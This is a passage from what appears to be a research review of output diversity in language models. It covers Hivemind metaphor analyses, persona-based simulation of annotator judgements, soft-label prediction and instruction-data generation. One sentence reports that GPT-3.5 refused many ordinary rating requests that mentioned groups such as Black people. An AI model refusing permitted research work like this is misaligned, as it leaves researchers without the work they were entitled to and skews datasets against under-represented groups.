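Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas. They used the original responses of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 requests, a clustering program sorted the responses by their embeddings. For 15 requests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read the responses and assigned each to one core idea, without using embeddings. The results were:

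| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues, min-p) | not given | 81% | 61% |

Two responses can therefore have a similarity score above 0.8 even when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. The score is also a weak predictor of whether Claude labels two responses as sharing an idea. Given one pair labelled as sharing an idea and one labelled as not, the pair that shares an idea has the higher score only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

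The critique explains only part of the Hivemind effect. Pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so the models do seem to repeat ideas. Neither team compared the responses with human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown how much of this is specific to models. The different-idea pairs also all come from models, and any writing style that models share could be raising the similarity of those pairs.

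The test with the 50 most similar responses has a related weakness: it is hard to say what number of models would be worrying. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models on average. The observed number, eight, is closer to the result for fully distinct models, which is one, than to the result for a random mix. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a result of one as "collapse", although Jiang and colleagues use it to represent models that never overlap.

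### Metaphors about time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 25 models' answers in two dimensions and reported two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude record everything that each response compared time to. They did this for 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models and for 2,150 answers from the 43 original models. An answer could contain several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%:

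| | 15 models, all answers | 15 models, one metaphor per answer | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | Sculptor, 18.4% | Pickpocket, 5.2% | Thief, 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of metaphors | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

The description of two clusters was wrong, since weaving is only one of many minor alternatives to the river. The responses still show little variety, because many of the less common metaphors come from five of the 15 models, which often listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the original models, one that wrote long brainstorming lists supplied over a third of all the metaphors, and without it the effective number falls from 7.11 to 2.05.

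These menus fit the earlier finding that lists produce more variety than single answers. They also show how much an effective number can depend on the counting method. An effective number near two might suggest two equally popular metaphors when in fact one dominates and several others are rare, so the share of the most common idea should always accompany the effective number.

Time is also an unusually uniform topic. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about 12 subjects and had Claude assign one idea to each of 100 answers per subject, then repeated this with a second sample. The most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% about change, but only 23% about nature. The effective number of ideas ranged from 1.57 for change to 4.90 for nature.

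People might also favour the river as a metaphor for time. The metaphor goes back to Heraclitus, so a model that repeats it could be copying human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the crowdworkers' answers and didn't use the results. Anyone who now pays people online for a human baseline faces the same problem.

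Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper. The main figures are the same, but the captions about the two clusters and about repetition within a model are milder than the versions Schaeffer and colleagues quote, and so is the passage on min-p. Jiang and colleagues had also written that the convergence on a few metaphors reveals "the depth of" the Artificial Hivemind, and the revision drops those three words. The revision does not cite the reanalysis, so the changes may have had another cause.

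### Higher scores without more ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that only changes to training can help. The failure of one sampling rule, min-p, is weak evidence about other remedies, and they argue that the human ratings collected by min-p's developers never showed that it increases diversity. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor request on all 12 subjects and 15 models. One asked for an original metaphor that avoids clichés, and another told the model to avoid whatever most language models would say.

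The scores rose most when the model was told it was a poet known for startling imagery. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of this wording with effective rank, a metric related to the Vendi Score and computed from the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. The effective rank of all the models' pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that chance could easily explain. Among the answers that Claude could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But Claude could not classify 20% of the answers to the ordinary request, or between 39% and 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings. Some of these may contain rare ideas that were not counted.

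Rewording a request reliably raises measured diversity, but most of the gain may be in imagery, vocabulary and sentence structure. A developer who judged a set of opinions by an embedding score alone could mistake this for a wider range of views. Checking a sample for distinct reasons, as Hayati and colleagues did with their clusters, would reduce that risk.

### Differences within and between models

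When a set pools answers from several models, a single score also doesn't show whether the variety comes from within each model or from differences between models. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two forests that each contain 50 species. In one, every plot has all 50, while in the other, each plot has only one and the species differs between plots. The forests are equally varied overall, but a visitor to a single plot would see much less variety in the second.

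To separate the two sources, they use Rao's quadratic entropy, which is mean pairwise distance with each text also compared with itself. If every model contributes the same number of answers, the total splits exactly into a part within models and a part between them:

*Q*(pooled) = *Q*(within models) + *Q*(between models).

Averaged over the 12 metaphor subjects, the spread was 0.19 within a model and 0.34 in the pool. Differences between models therefore accounted for 0.15, or 44% of the total, so by this measure mixing models adds considerable variety. The within-model spread corresponds to an average similarity of 0.805, which agrees with the original Hivemind result and suggests that newer models are about as repetitive as earlier ones.

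The variety that comes from mixing models may lie more in the writing than in the content, however. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 features of their texts, from embedding similarity to sentence structure and the use of lists. For each feature they measured the average distance between two answers to one request from the same model, between two such answers from different models, and between random answers from the whole collection. They combined these into a score:

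*N* = (*D*ᵣₐₙdₒₘ − *D*different models) / (*D*ᵣₐₙdₒₘ − *D*same model).

A score of 1 means that answers from two models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as random answers. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, the highest of all the features. BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences, scored 0.341, and how models end their answers scored 0.101. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

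The embedding score needs careful interpretation because it uses random answers that mostly respond to different requests, the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. The average embedding distance was 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 between random answers. Because random answers are so far apart, *N* is high even though answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model.

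Qiu and colleagues also had eight annotators rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and form, with three ratings for each pair. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that used the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence. With only 90 pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain. Embedding similarity had almost no relation to the ratings for form, which depended more on length, headings and lists. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

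The same study followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while answers from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. Embedding similarity was an exception, as different models converged on that measure. Repeatedly sampling one recent model therefore seems a worse way to build a dataset than it was two years ago. The case for mixing models is stronger for wording and layout than for ideas.

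### Generated text beside human text

A few studies compare models with people. *EPSVEC* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating synthetic data from private records, compares real IMDb film reviews with reviews by Llama 3.1 8B. Reviews by the instruction-tuned version of Llama had far fewer distinct three-word openings than those by people. The proportion of new openings also fell quickly as the model wrote more reviews, which suggests that it was reusing a small set of templates.

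A language model acting as judge nevertheless rated these reviews higher in quality than the real ones. A classifier trained on real reviews to tell positive from negative was nearly always right about the instruction-tuned model's reviews but less accurate on real ones, probably because people often mix praise and complaint. A filter that keeps the best-written and least ambiguous reviews would therefore tend to remove what makes human reviews varied.

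Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used MAUVE, a score of how closely the overall distribution of generated text matches that of real text. The models below received the same two example reviews in their prompts. In a further test, the researchers trained a classifier on each set and measured its accuracy on real reviews:

| Source of the reviews | MAUVE (0 to 100) | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
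|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 89.3 | 90.7% |
| Base model | 28.6 | 86.3% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.8 | 84.4% |

MAUVE's absolute values depend heavily on its settings, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps. The base model's reviews were much closer to human writing, but a classifier trained on them was only slightly better. Narrow data may do little harm when the task is to tell praise from criticism, which usually has a right answer. The same may not be true of subjective tasks, where a model most needs to learn the mixed and unusual cases.

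*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison. The researchers collected 1,477 maths problems from a published school curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays. Six models then wrote problems for the same curriculum units and comments on the same essays. The researchers removed outputs that were wrong, unclear or irrelevant, so that bad outputs wouldn't inflate the measured diversity.

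When the models were asked directly, their outputs were on average 51% more similar to one another than the human ones by embeddings, and 78% more similar in their short word sequences. The gap remained when Tan and colleagues masked superficial details, such as the names and numbers in the maths problems. They used the same embedding model as the Hivemind study, which lacked this kind of human comparison.

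The comparison for maths is a little unfair to the models, though. Textbook writers presumably plan their problems as a set and avoid repeating themselves, and Tan and colleagues also removed duplicates from the human problems. A model asked for a single problem has no earlier ones to avoid. Requests for several problems at once make for a fairer test, and Tan and colleagues tried two of these. One was Verbalized Sampling, with 20 responses per request, and the other asked for 20 responses that represent diverse instructional values. For maths problems, the average similarities were:

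| Source of the maths problems | Original text | Names and numbers masked |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum writers | 0.347 | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.2, direct request | 0.651 | 0.693 |
| GPT-5.2, Verbalized Sampling | 0.391 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct request | 0.536 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Verbalized Sampling | 0.342 | 0.475 |

With Verbalized Sampling, Gemini wrote problems that were as varied as the curriculum's by this embedding measure, even after masking. A developer who looked only at embeddings would conclude that the prompt had fixed the lack of variety.

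Tan and colleagues also classified the problems by what students have to do. A "compute" problem might have them solve 3*x* + 5 = 20, and an "analyse" problem might have them explain another student's mistake. Claude labelled the problems, and its labels matched manual ones in 88% of a sample. Compute problems made up about 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of those the models wrote after direct requests. Diversity prompts lowered the models' share to 64%, but hardly increased the share of problems in which students analyse reasoning, connect representations or create something. Without those prompts, analysing and connecting problems each made up less than 1% of the models' output.

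In the essay comments too, the models exaggerated what was already the most common human practice. Requests for mechanical fixes appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models', and outright corrections appeared in 25% and 56%, respectively. Diversity prompts reduced the requests for mechanical fixes only slightly, but they expanded the vocabulary of nearly every type of comment.

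When generating opinions, a model could word one objection to hard work in many ways, much as it produced many new settings for the same calculation in teaching materials. Detecting this requires categories that suit the subject and human examples that show how often each category should appear.

### Which topics disappear

Tan and colleagues could identify what was missing because they had categories of teaching to look for. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tried something similar for proposals on public problems. They wrote 64 versions of a request for a solution to climate change and sampled 50 answers per version from each of 29 models, for a total of 92,800 answers. They used a language model to extract keywords from the answers, then grouped the keywords into 48 topics using automatic clustering and manual checking.

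Peter and colleagues compared base models with versions released after instruction tuning and, usually, preference tuning. They measured diversity as the mean pairwise distance between keywords, which avoids counting a base model's irrelevant rambling as diversity. They also estimated how this tuning changed the chance that an answer would mention each topic, allowing for differences between model families and between wordings of the request.

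The later training reduced the overall spread and made some topics much more common. Renewable energy gained most, with a log-odds ratio of 3.8 for the large trained models compared with the smaller base models, so the odds of an answer mentioning it were about 45 (e^3.8) times as high. If 10% of the base models' answers mentioned renewable energy, about 83% of the large trained models' answers would. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became much rarer.

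Nuclear energy also became rarer in the open models, but cheaper models from leading companies mentioned it much more often. A topic that is rare in one family of models may therefore be common in another, so it is worth checking several models before deciding that a view is hard to generate.

The pattern was similar for poverty and homelessness. The mean distance between keywords fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Universal basic income and retraining became more prominent, while reforms to pensions and the role of landlords became less so. Differences in style can't explain these changes in the substance of the proposals.

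Asking the leading models to brainstorm varied solutions before answering the climate question restored some of the range of topics. But social and political approaches and alternative economic systems still almost never appeared, and clean transport appeared less often than before. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, stayed closer to the base models' mix of topics, though it also suppressed some of them.

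Part of the narrowing may come from the wording of the requests, which were for the "best" or "most promising" solution, often in a single sentence. A model trained to follow instructions would reasonably respond with the most widely supported proposal. Asking for as many solutions as possible would better test how many a model can produce.

Peter and colleagues used base models as their baseline because human texts vary in audience and purpose, which would make a controlled comparison difficult. They argue that this choice makes their estimate conservative, since a base model has already lost some of the variety in human writing. But a base model is an awkward standard for deciding what belongs in a training set, because it reflects how often people write about an idea rather than how many people support it.

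## Do generated opinions and judgements match those of real people?

Generated opinions can stand in for human disagreement only if they vary in roughly the same way as people's opinions. Testing this requires human answers to the same question about the same items. Hayati and colleagues compared models with crowdworkers by counting distinct reasons, which shows how many reasons a model can list but not how common each one is among people.

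Ratings allow a closer comparison. Researchers can check how far a model's rating of each text is from the average or majority human rating. They can also compare the whole distribution of model ratings with the human distribution (distributional fidelity), or compare the model's ratings with those from one group, such as Black annotators (group fidelity).

### A distance between two sets of ratings

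Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give an example of how much an average can hide. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment that swears while attacking laws about women's bodies. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The table also shows the probabilities that Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, assigned to each rating, with and without a profile of the person it was meant to represent:

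| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Llama, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 3.47 |
| Llama, profile of a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Llama, profile of a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.20 |

The men and women have the same average, but the men all chose moderate ratings, while three of the four women chose one end of the scale or the other. The earth mover's distance captures this difference. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. If *P*ₖ is the share of ratings at point *k* or below in one set, and *Q*ₖ is the same share in the other, the distance on a five-point scale is

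*D* = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, summed over *k* = 1 to 4.

For the men these running totals are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and for the women they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The gaps add up to a distance *D* of 1. We get the same distance by shifting the women's ratings to match the men's. Shifting half of them from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and shifting a quarter of them from 5 to 3 adds another 0.5. The largest possible distance is 4, so Occhipinti and colleagues report a similarity of 1 − *D*/4, which is 0.75 here. Unlike total variation distance, this measure penalizes confusing a 1 with a 5 more than confusing a 1 with a 2.

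Without a profile, Llama's distance is 0.97 from the men's ratings and 1.45 from the women's. Giving it a man's profile reduces the distance from the men's ratings to 0.35, but giving it a woman's profile reduces the distance from the women's ratings only to 1.30.

With the woman's profile, the model assigns 84% probability to the lowest rating, although one of the four women chose the highest. This is called flattening, which means too little variation within a group. The model's average for women is also 1.25 points below its average for men, although the real averages were equal. This is called exaggeration, which means too much difference between groups. Flattening would occur alone if every simulated woman gave the women's true average, and exaggeration would occur alone if the simulated women varied realistically around an average too far from the men's.

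(Four people are too few to show what women or men in general think of the comment. The full comparison covers 7,210 texts, but with only about six ratings per text, the human figures for any single text are rough.)

### What persona prompting recovers

There is some evidence that personas do more than add noise. In 2024, Fröhling and colleagues took 1,000 personas from Persona Hub, a collection of character sketches that language models wrote in response to web pages. One describes a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who often has Sunday barbecues. Two small open models labelled 571 posts as toxic or not, once as each persona and 1,000 times with no persona.

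Agreement with the human majority varied much more between personas than between repeated runs without a persona. When the researchers reran the personas with the highest, middling and lowest agreement 30 times each, their ranking stayed almost the same, so a persona has a repeatable effect on the labels. Repeatability alone doesn't show that the effect matches differences between real people. The majority vote of a group of personas also came no closer to the human majority as the group grew to 100.

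Fröhling and colleagues also tested whether personas reproduce known differences between people. An earlier study of human annotators had found that conservatives were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. The researchers took neutral descriptions and inserted the word "black" or "conservative". These are the average toxicity ratings out of 5:

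| Posts | Model | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | Qwen | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| African American English | Mistral | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Anti-Black | Qwen | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral | 4.51 | 4.58 |

Three of the four differences are in the expected direction, but all are below a tenth of a point, and only Qwen's difference on anti-Black posts is statistically significant. The effect is much clearer for some individual posts. For a friendly greeting that uses a reclaimed racial slur, Qwen's ratings were 2.31 points lower with Black personas than with conservative ones, which fits what the human study found for such posts. But the researchers chose the posts with the largest gaps, so these examples aren't typical.

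Occhipinti and colleagues report the broadest favourable result. They tested 23 open models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, and compared each model's probabilities with the ratings given by the group named in the profile. For base models, adding a profile improved the match for every group, and it improved the overall match for 10 of the 11 models.

The average gain was only 0.014 on the similarity scale, though. Without profiles, instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than base models, so switching to an instruction-tuned model would help far more than adding a profile to a base model. Profiles made almost no difference on average to the 12 instruction-tuned models, helping five and hurting five.

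### Whose ratings a model matches by default

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' ratings of the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails with ratings from a demographically representative US sample. When the models were given no persona, their ratings on both tasks were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators.

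Part of that gap could be a statistical artefact, because a group's average is noisier when fewer of its members rate each text, and predictions tend to be further from a noisier average. When Occhipinti and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of raters, the gaps shrank, but White annotators remained the closest match for the instruction-tuned models and most base models. Before this correction, the average difference in similarity between White and Black annotators was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, equivalent to moving about a fifth of all ratings by one point.

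Sun and colleagues then named a group in the question, for example by asking how offensive a White person would find the text. This brought GPT-3.5's offensiveness ratings closer to those of Black annotators but had no effect on GPT-4's. For politeness, it moved both models' ratings further from those of Black annotators. Some models, particularly GPT-3.5, also refused many requests, especially when the prompt mentioned groups such as Black people. Because of these refusals, a dataset built this way could have the fewest ratings for the groups it most needs to represent.

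Demographic descriptions may carry too little information. A model that perfectly simulated the average 60-year-old would still miss most of the differences between 60-year-olds. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does, and they warn against inferring an individual's judgements from group membership.

### Flattening within groups

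*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared language models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. The participants answered questions in their own words about their lives, politics and whether certain messages were toxic. Four models answered the same questions 100 times for each identity.

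The models' answers varied less than the human ones for nearly every identity, on nearly all of the four diversity measures. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, such as degrees of political ideology, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, while one human respondent described using both "he" and "they" and finding the matter complicated.

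The count of categories may overstate the problem, because GPT-3.5 sorted all the models' answers while each person sorted their own. A hundred people probably interpret a five-point scale less consistently than one model does. But the researchers also found less variety in the models' answers when they compared the texts directly. Raising GPT-4's temperature did not fix this. By 1.4, its output had become incoherent but was still less varied than human answers on three of the four measures. The models date from 2023, but later evidence of repetitive output suggests the problem has not gone away.

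A study of labels from August 2025 points the same way. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, built personas from what was known about the annotators of two datasets and had Llama 2 13B relabel the texts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Fleiss' kappa. The ranges below run from a temperature of 0.8 to a temperature of 0:

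| Dataset | Human annotators | Individual personas | Group personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit | 0.35 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.55–0.75 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 0.65 | 0.60–0.91 | 0.62–0.93 |

On the Brexit tweets, the personas agreed with one another far more than people did. For the chatbot conversations, the highest temperature lowered the personas' agreement to about the human level, but random variation can do that without reproducing anyone's views. Only two of the eight personas for that dataset resembled any real annotator. Seven of the eight people were closest to the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia.

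The wording of the prompt makes the Brexit comparison harder to interpret. The human annotators looked for hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration, while the question in the published example of a group prompt is whether a statement expresses hate "towards Brexit". A tweet that insults immigrants while praising Brexit would get different answers to those two questions, so the wording could explain some of the mismatch with people.

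Instruction tuning seems to contribute to the loss of variety in generated judgements. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over the five ratings, on a scale from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (equal across all five). Base models averaged 0.919 and instruction-tuned models 0.274. Base models don't necessarily match people better, since a model that can't predict people's ratings well can also produce a nearly even spread.

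### Exaggeration between groups

To test whether profiles create realistic differences, Occhipinti and colleagues measured how much each profile shifted the models' ratings and how far each group's real ratings were from the overall human average. Subtracting one group's figure from another's gives the gap between the groups. These are the gaps for the instruction-tuned models, in points on a five-point scale:

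| Task | Gap | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.28 | +0.42 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.12 | −0.19 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | +0.12 | +0.06 |

With the profiles, the models exaggerated the gap between Black and White annotators on offensiveness by about half, and produced a gap between women and men where real people had almost none. But on intimacy, they came close to the real gap between Black and White annotators and understated the gap between women and men. On politeness, they got the direction of the gap between Black and White annotators wrong.

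The errors mostly affected minority groups. Asking an instruction-tuned model to rate offensiveness as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074. The profile of a Black woman lowered similarity by 0.087, the largest effect in the study. Larger models were no better at using profiles.

A profile can also bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without capturing how that group differs from others. Without a profile, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did, and nearly any profile raised their ratings. This brought them closer to the human ratings, but only five of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction that the group differed from the average. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore attribute the gain mainly to correcting a general error. Testing personas against a control, such as the profile of a different group, would show whether the right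 profile helps more than the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models give stereotyped answers because web text rarely states who wrote it, and when it does mention a group, the author may well be an outsider. They compared the models' answers with answers from real members of each group and from outsiders asked to answer as members. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the real members' answers. When asked about immigration from that perspective, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

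This did not happen when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, perhaps because that task leaves less room to portray a character. Signalling identity with a name instead of a demographic label often made the answers generated for Black men and women more like those of real Black men and women. Demographic labels are unnecessary if the aim is only to cover more ideas, because random personas with hobbies and pets usually produced the widest range.

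### Predicting the whole spread

A developer can have a model predict how a whole set of annotators will divide, instead of simulating people one at a time. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to make such predictions, the third in the Learning With Disagreements series. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for at least one of four datasets. One task was to predict the soft label for each item, and another was to predict each annotator's own label.

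The table shows the distance between predicted and human soft labels for some of the systems, so lower is better. This is the earth mover's distance for sarcasm and paraphrase, which used rating scales, and the sum of absolute differences for the other tasks. In the inference task, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
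| Opt-ICL (overall winner) | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.928 | 0.466 | 1.797 | 0.356 |
| Same prediction for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

Opt-ICL is a language model fine-tuned on the competition's data. For each annotator, it receives as many of that person's earlier labels as fit in the prompt and predicts the next one. The system combines these predictions into a soft label. All three top teams built their soft labels from individual predictions. In Opt-ICL's own tests, including the earlier labels brought large gains, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference.

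Individual judgements were still hard to predict. For irony, Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition only shows how well a system can predict the judgements of known people. A developer without human labels would need a system that can predict the judgements of new people, which the competition did not test.

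Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, help explain why past labels are so useful. They studied four annotators who had labelled the same inference items and explained their choices. A classifier given a single label and explanation could tell which of the four had written it 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50, it was right 96.4% of the time. People have stable habits of judgement that no short persona describes. A model prompted with 50 of a person's examples imitated that person unreliably, while fine-tuning on the person's history worked better. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also found that fine-tuned models matched human judgements better than prompted ones.

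BoN Appetit, the third system in the table, was not trained on human labels. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had hoped to improve its predictions with best-of-N sampling, which works well in mathematics. A reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, predicted each soft label ten times, writing out its steps each time. A second model graded the steps, and the program kept the prediction whose steps got the best grades.

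On the sarcasm training data, the average distance from the human labels was 1.00 for a single prediction and 1.01 for the one the grading model scored highest. Averaging the ten predictions reduced the distance to 0.91, so the team submitted averages instead. The ten predictions often included a good one that the grading model failed to pick. Using the human labels to choose would have cut the distance to 0.51. The same grading procedure raised the rate of correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of maths problems, so a programming error is unlikely. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that the models' training rewarded precise steps in mathematics but not in reasoning about why people disagree, where the steps were vaguer.

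### Does reasoning help?

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning more widely, with 60 combinations of model and method on five datasets. It compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which were trained largely on problems with checkable answers. The models were given the original annotation guidelines and predicted what share of annotators would choose a given label.

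Asking the model for this share directly worked much better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. A stated proportion is therefore a better starting point for soft labels, although repeated sampling was better at finding the majority label.

The hardest items were those on which between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. The table shows the average error in the predicted share for these items, in percentage points. The language models' figures are averages over five sizes, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column is ModernBERT, a small model trained on thousands of human-labelled items:

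| Judgement | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 13.8 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that the way reasoning models are trained makes them worse at predicting disagreement, but the table supports a narrower claim. Reasoning models did worse than chat models that worked step by step, but on four of the five datasets they did better than chat models that answered directly. That advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

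The average errors for language models are all larger than that of a constant guess of 50%, which would be off by at most 16.7 points on these items. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models weren't told that the researchers had selected divisive items. But a source of soft labels has to identify which items divide people.

The researchers also read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the guidelines, with the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's response took account of people's different backgrounds. That assumption suits prescriptive annotation but removes the variation that descriptive annotation is meant to capture.

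### Sensitivity to task design

How a developer sets up the task can also change the split. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 reasonable designs, which differed in whether the model judged both properties together, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it stated its confidence. The definitions stayed the same, and each model labelled every tweet three times in each design.

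Repeating the same design gave consistent labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between designs, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

Human labels also depend on the design. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, which annotators had given in five versions of the task. They compared these with the six model designs that did not ask for confidence. The figures are the standard deviation between designs in the share of tweets that received each label:

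| Label | People | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.31 points | 4.63 points | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.70 points | 5.13 points | 1.9 |

The human and model versions were not identical, so the ratios are approximate. A more serious concern is that the effects differed in direction. Asking about both properties together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. Presenting tweets in batches raised the rate of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. A developer therefore can't predict how a design will affect a model by testing it on people, or even on another model.

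A model's stated confidence also does not reveal which labels are fragile. Stated confidence tracked the model's agreement with itself more closely than its agreement with people, and asking the model to state its confidence changed the labels it gave.

### Reading a split among personas

Suppose 20 personas split evenly on whether a comment is offensive, and so do 20 real people. If all ten simulated women call the comment offensive and all ten simulated men call it harmless, while the real women and men each split five to five, the simulation has understated disagreement within each group and exaggerated the difference between groups. These errors cancel out in the total, but measuring the spread within each group and the gap between groups separately would expose both.

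Checking generated judgements against those of real people requires human ratings from the groups in question, at least for a sample of items, with enough raters per item to show how much their judgements vary. Four per group, as in the Reddit example, would be too few. Annotators also sometimes contradict themselves, so having the same people rate the items again would show how close a match is realistic.

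A developer without human ratings can still rerun the personas with another reasonable design and another model. If the even split becomes 15 to five when the comment appears in a batch, the set-up partly produced it. An unchanged split would show that the labels are stable, but not that they match real people's opinions. The 84% that Llama put on the lowest rating for women could be just as stable, and only the women's own ratings showed that it was wrong.

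## Does a more diverse set of synthetic instructions train a better model?

Instruction-tuning researchers usually call a dataset "diverse" when it has many different instructions, even though each has only one answer. Such a dataset might include a request for a sonnet, a tax question and a question about hard work, but only one view on hard work.

### From near-duplicate filters to personas

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) showed that a model could write most of its own training instructions. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, they gave GPT-3, a base model, six of these tasks and two model-written ones, all picked at random, as examples for writing new tasks. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks.

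A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts.

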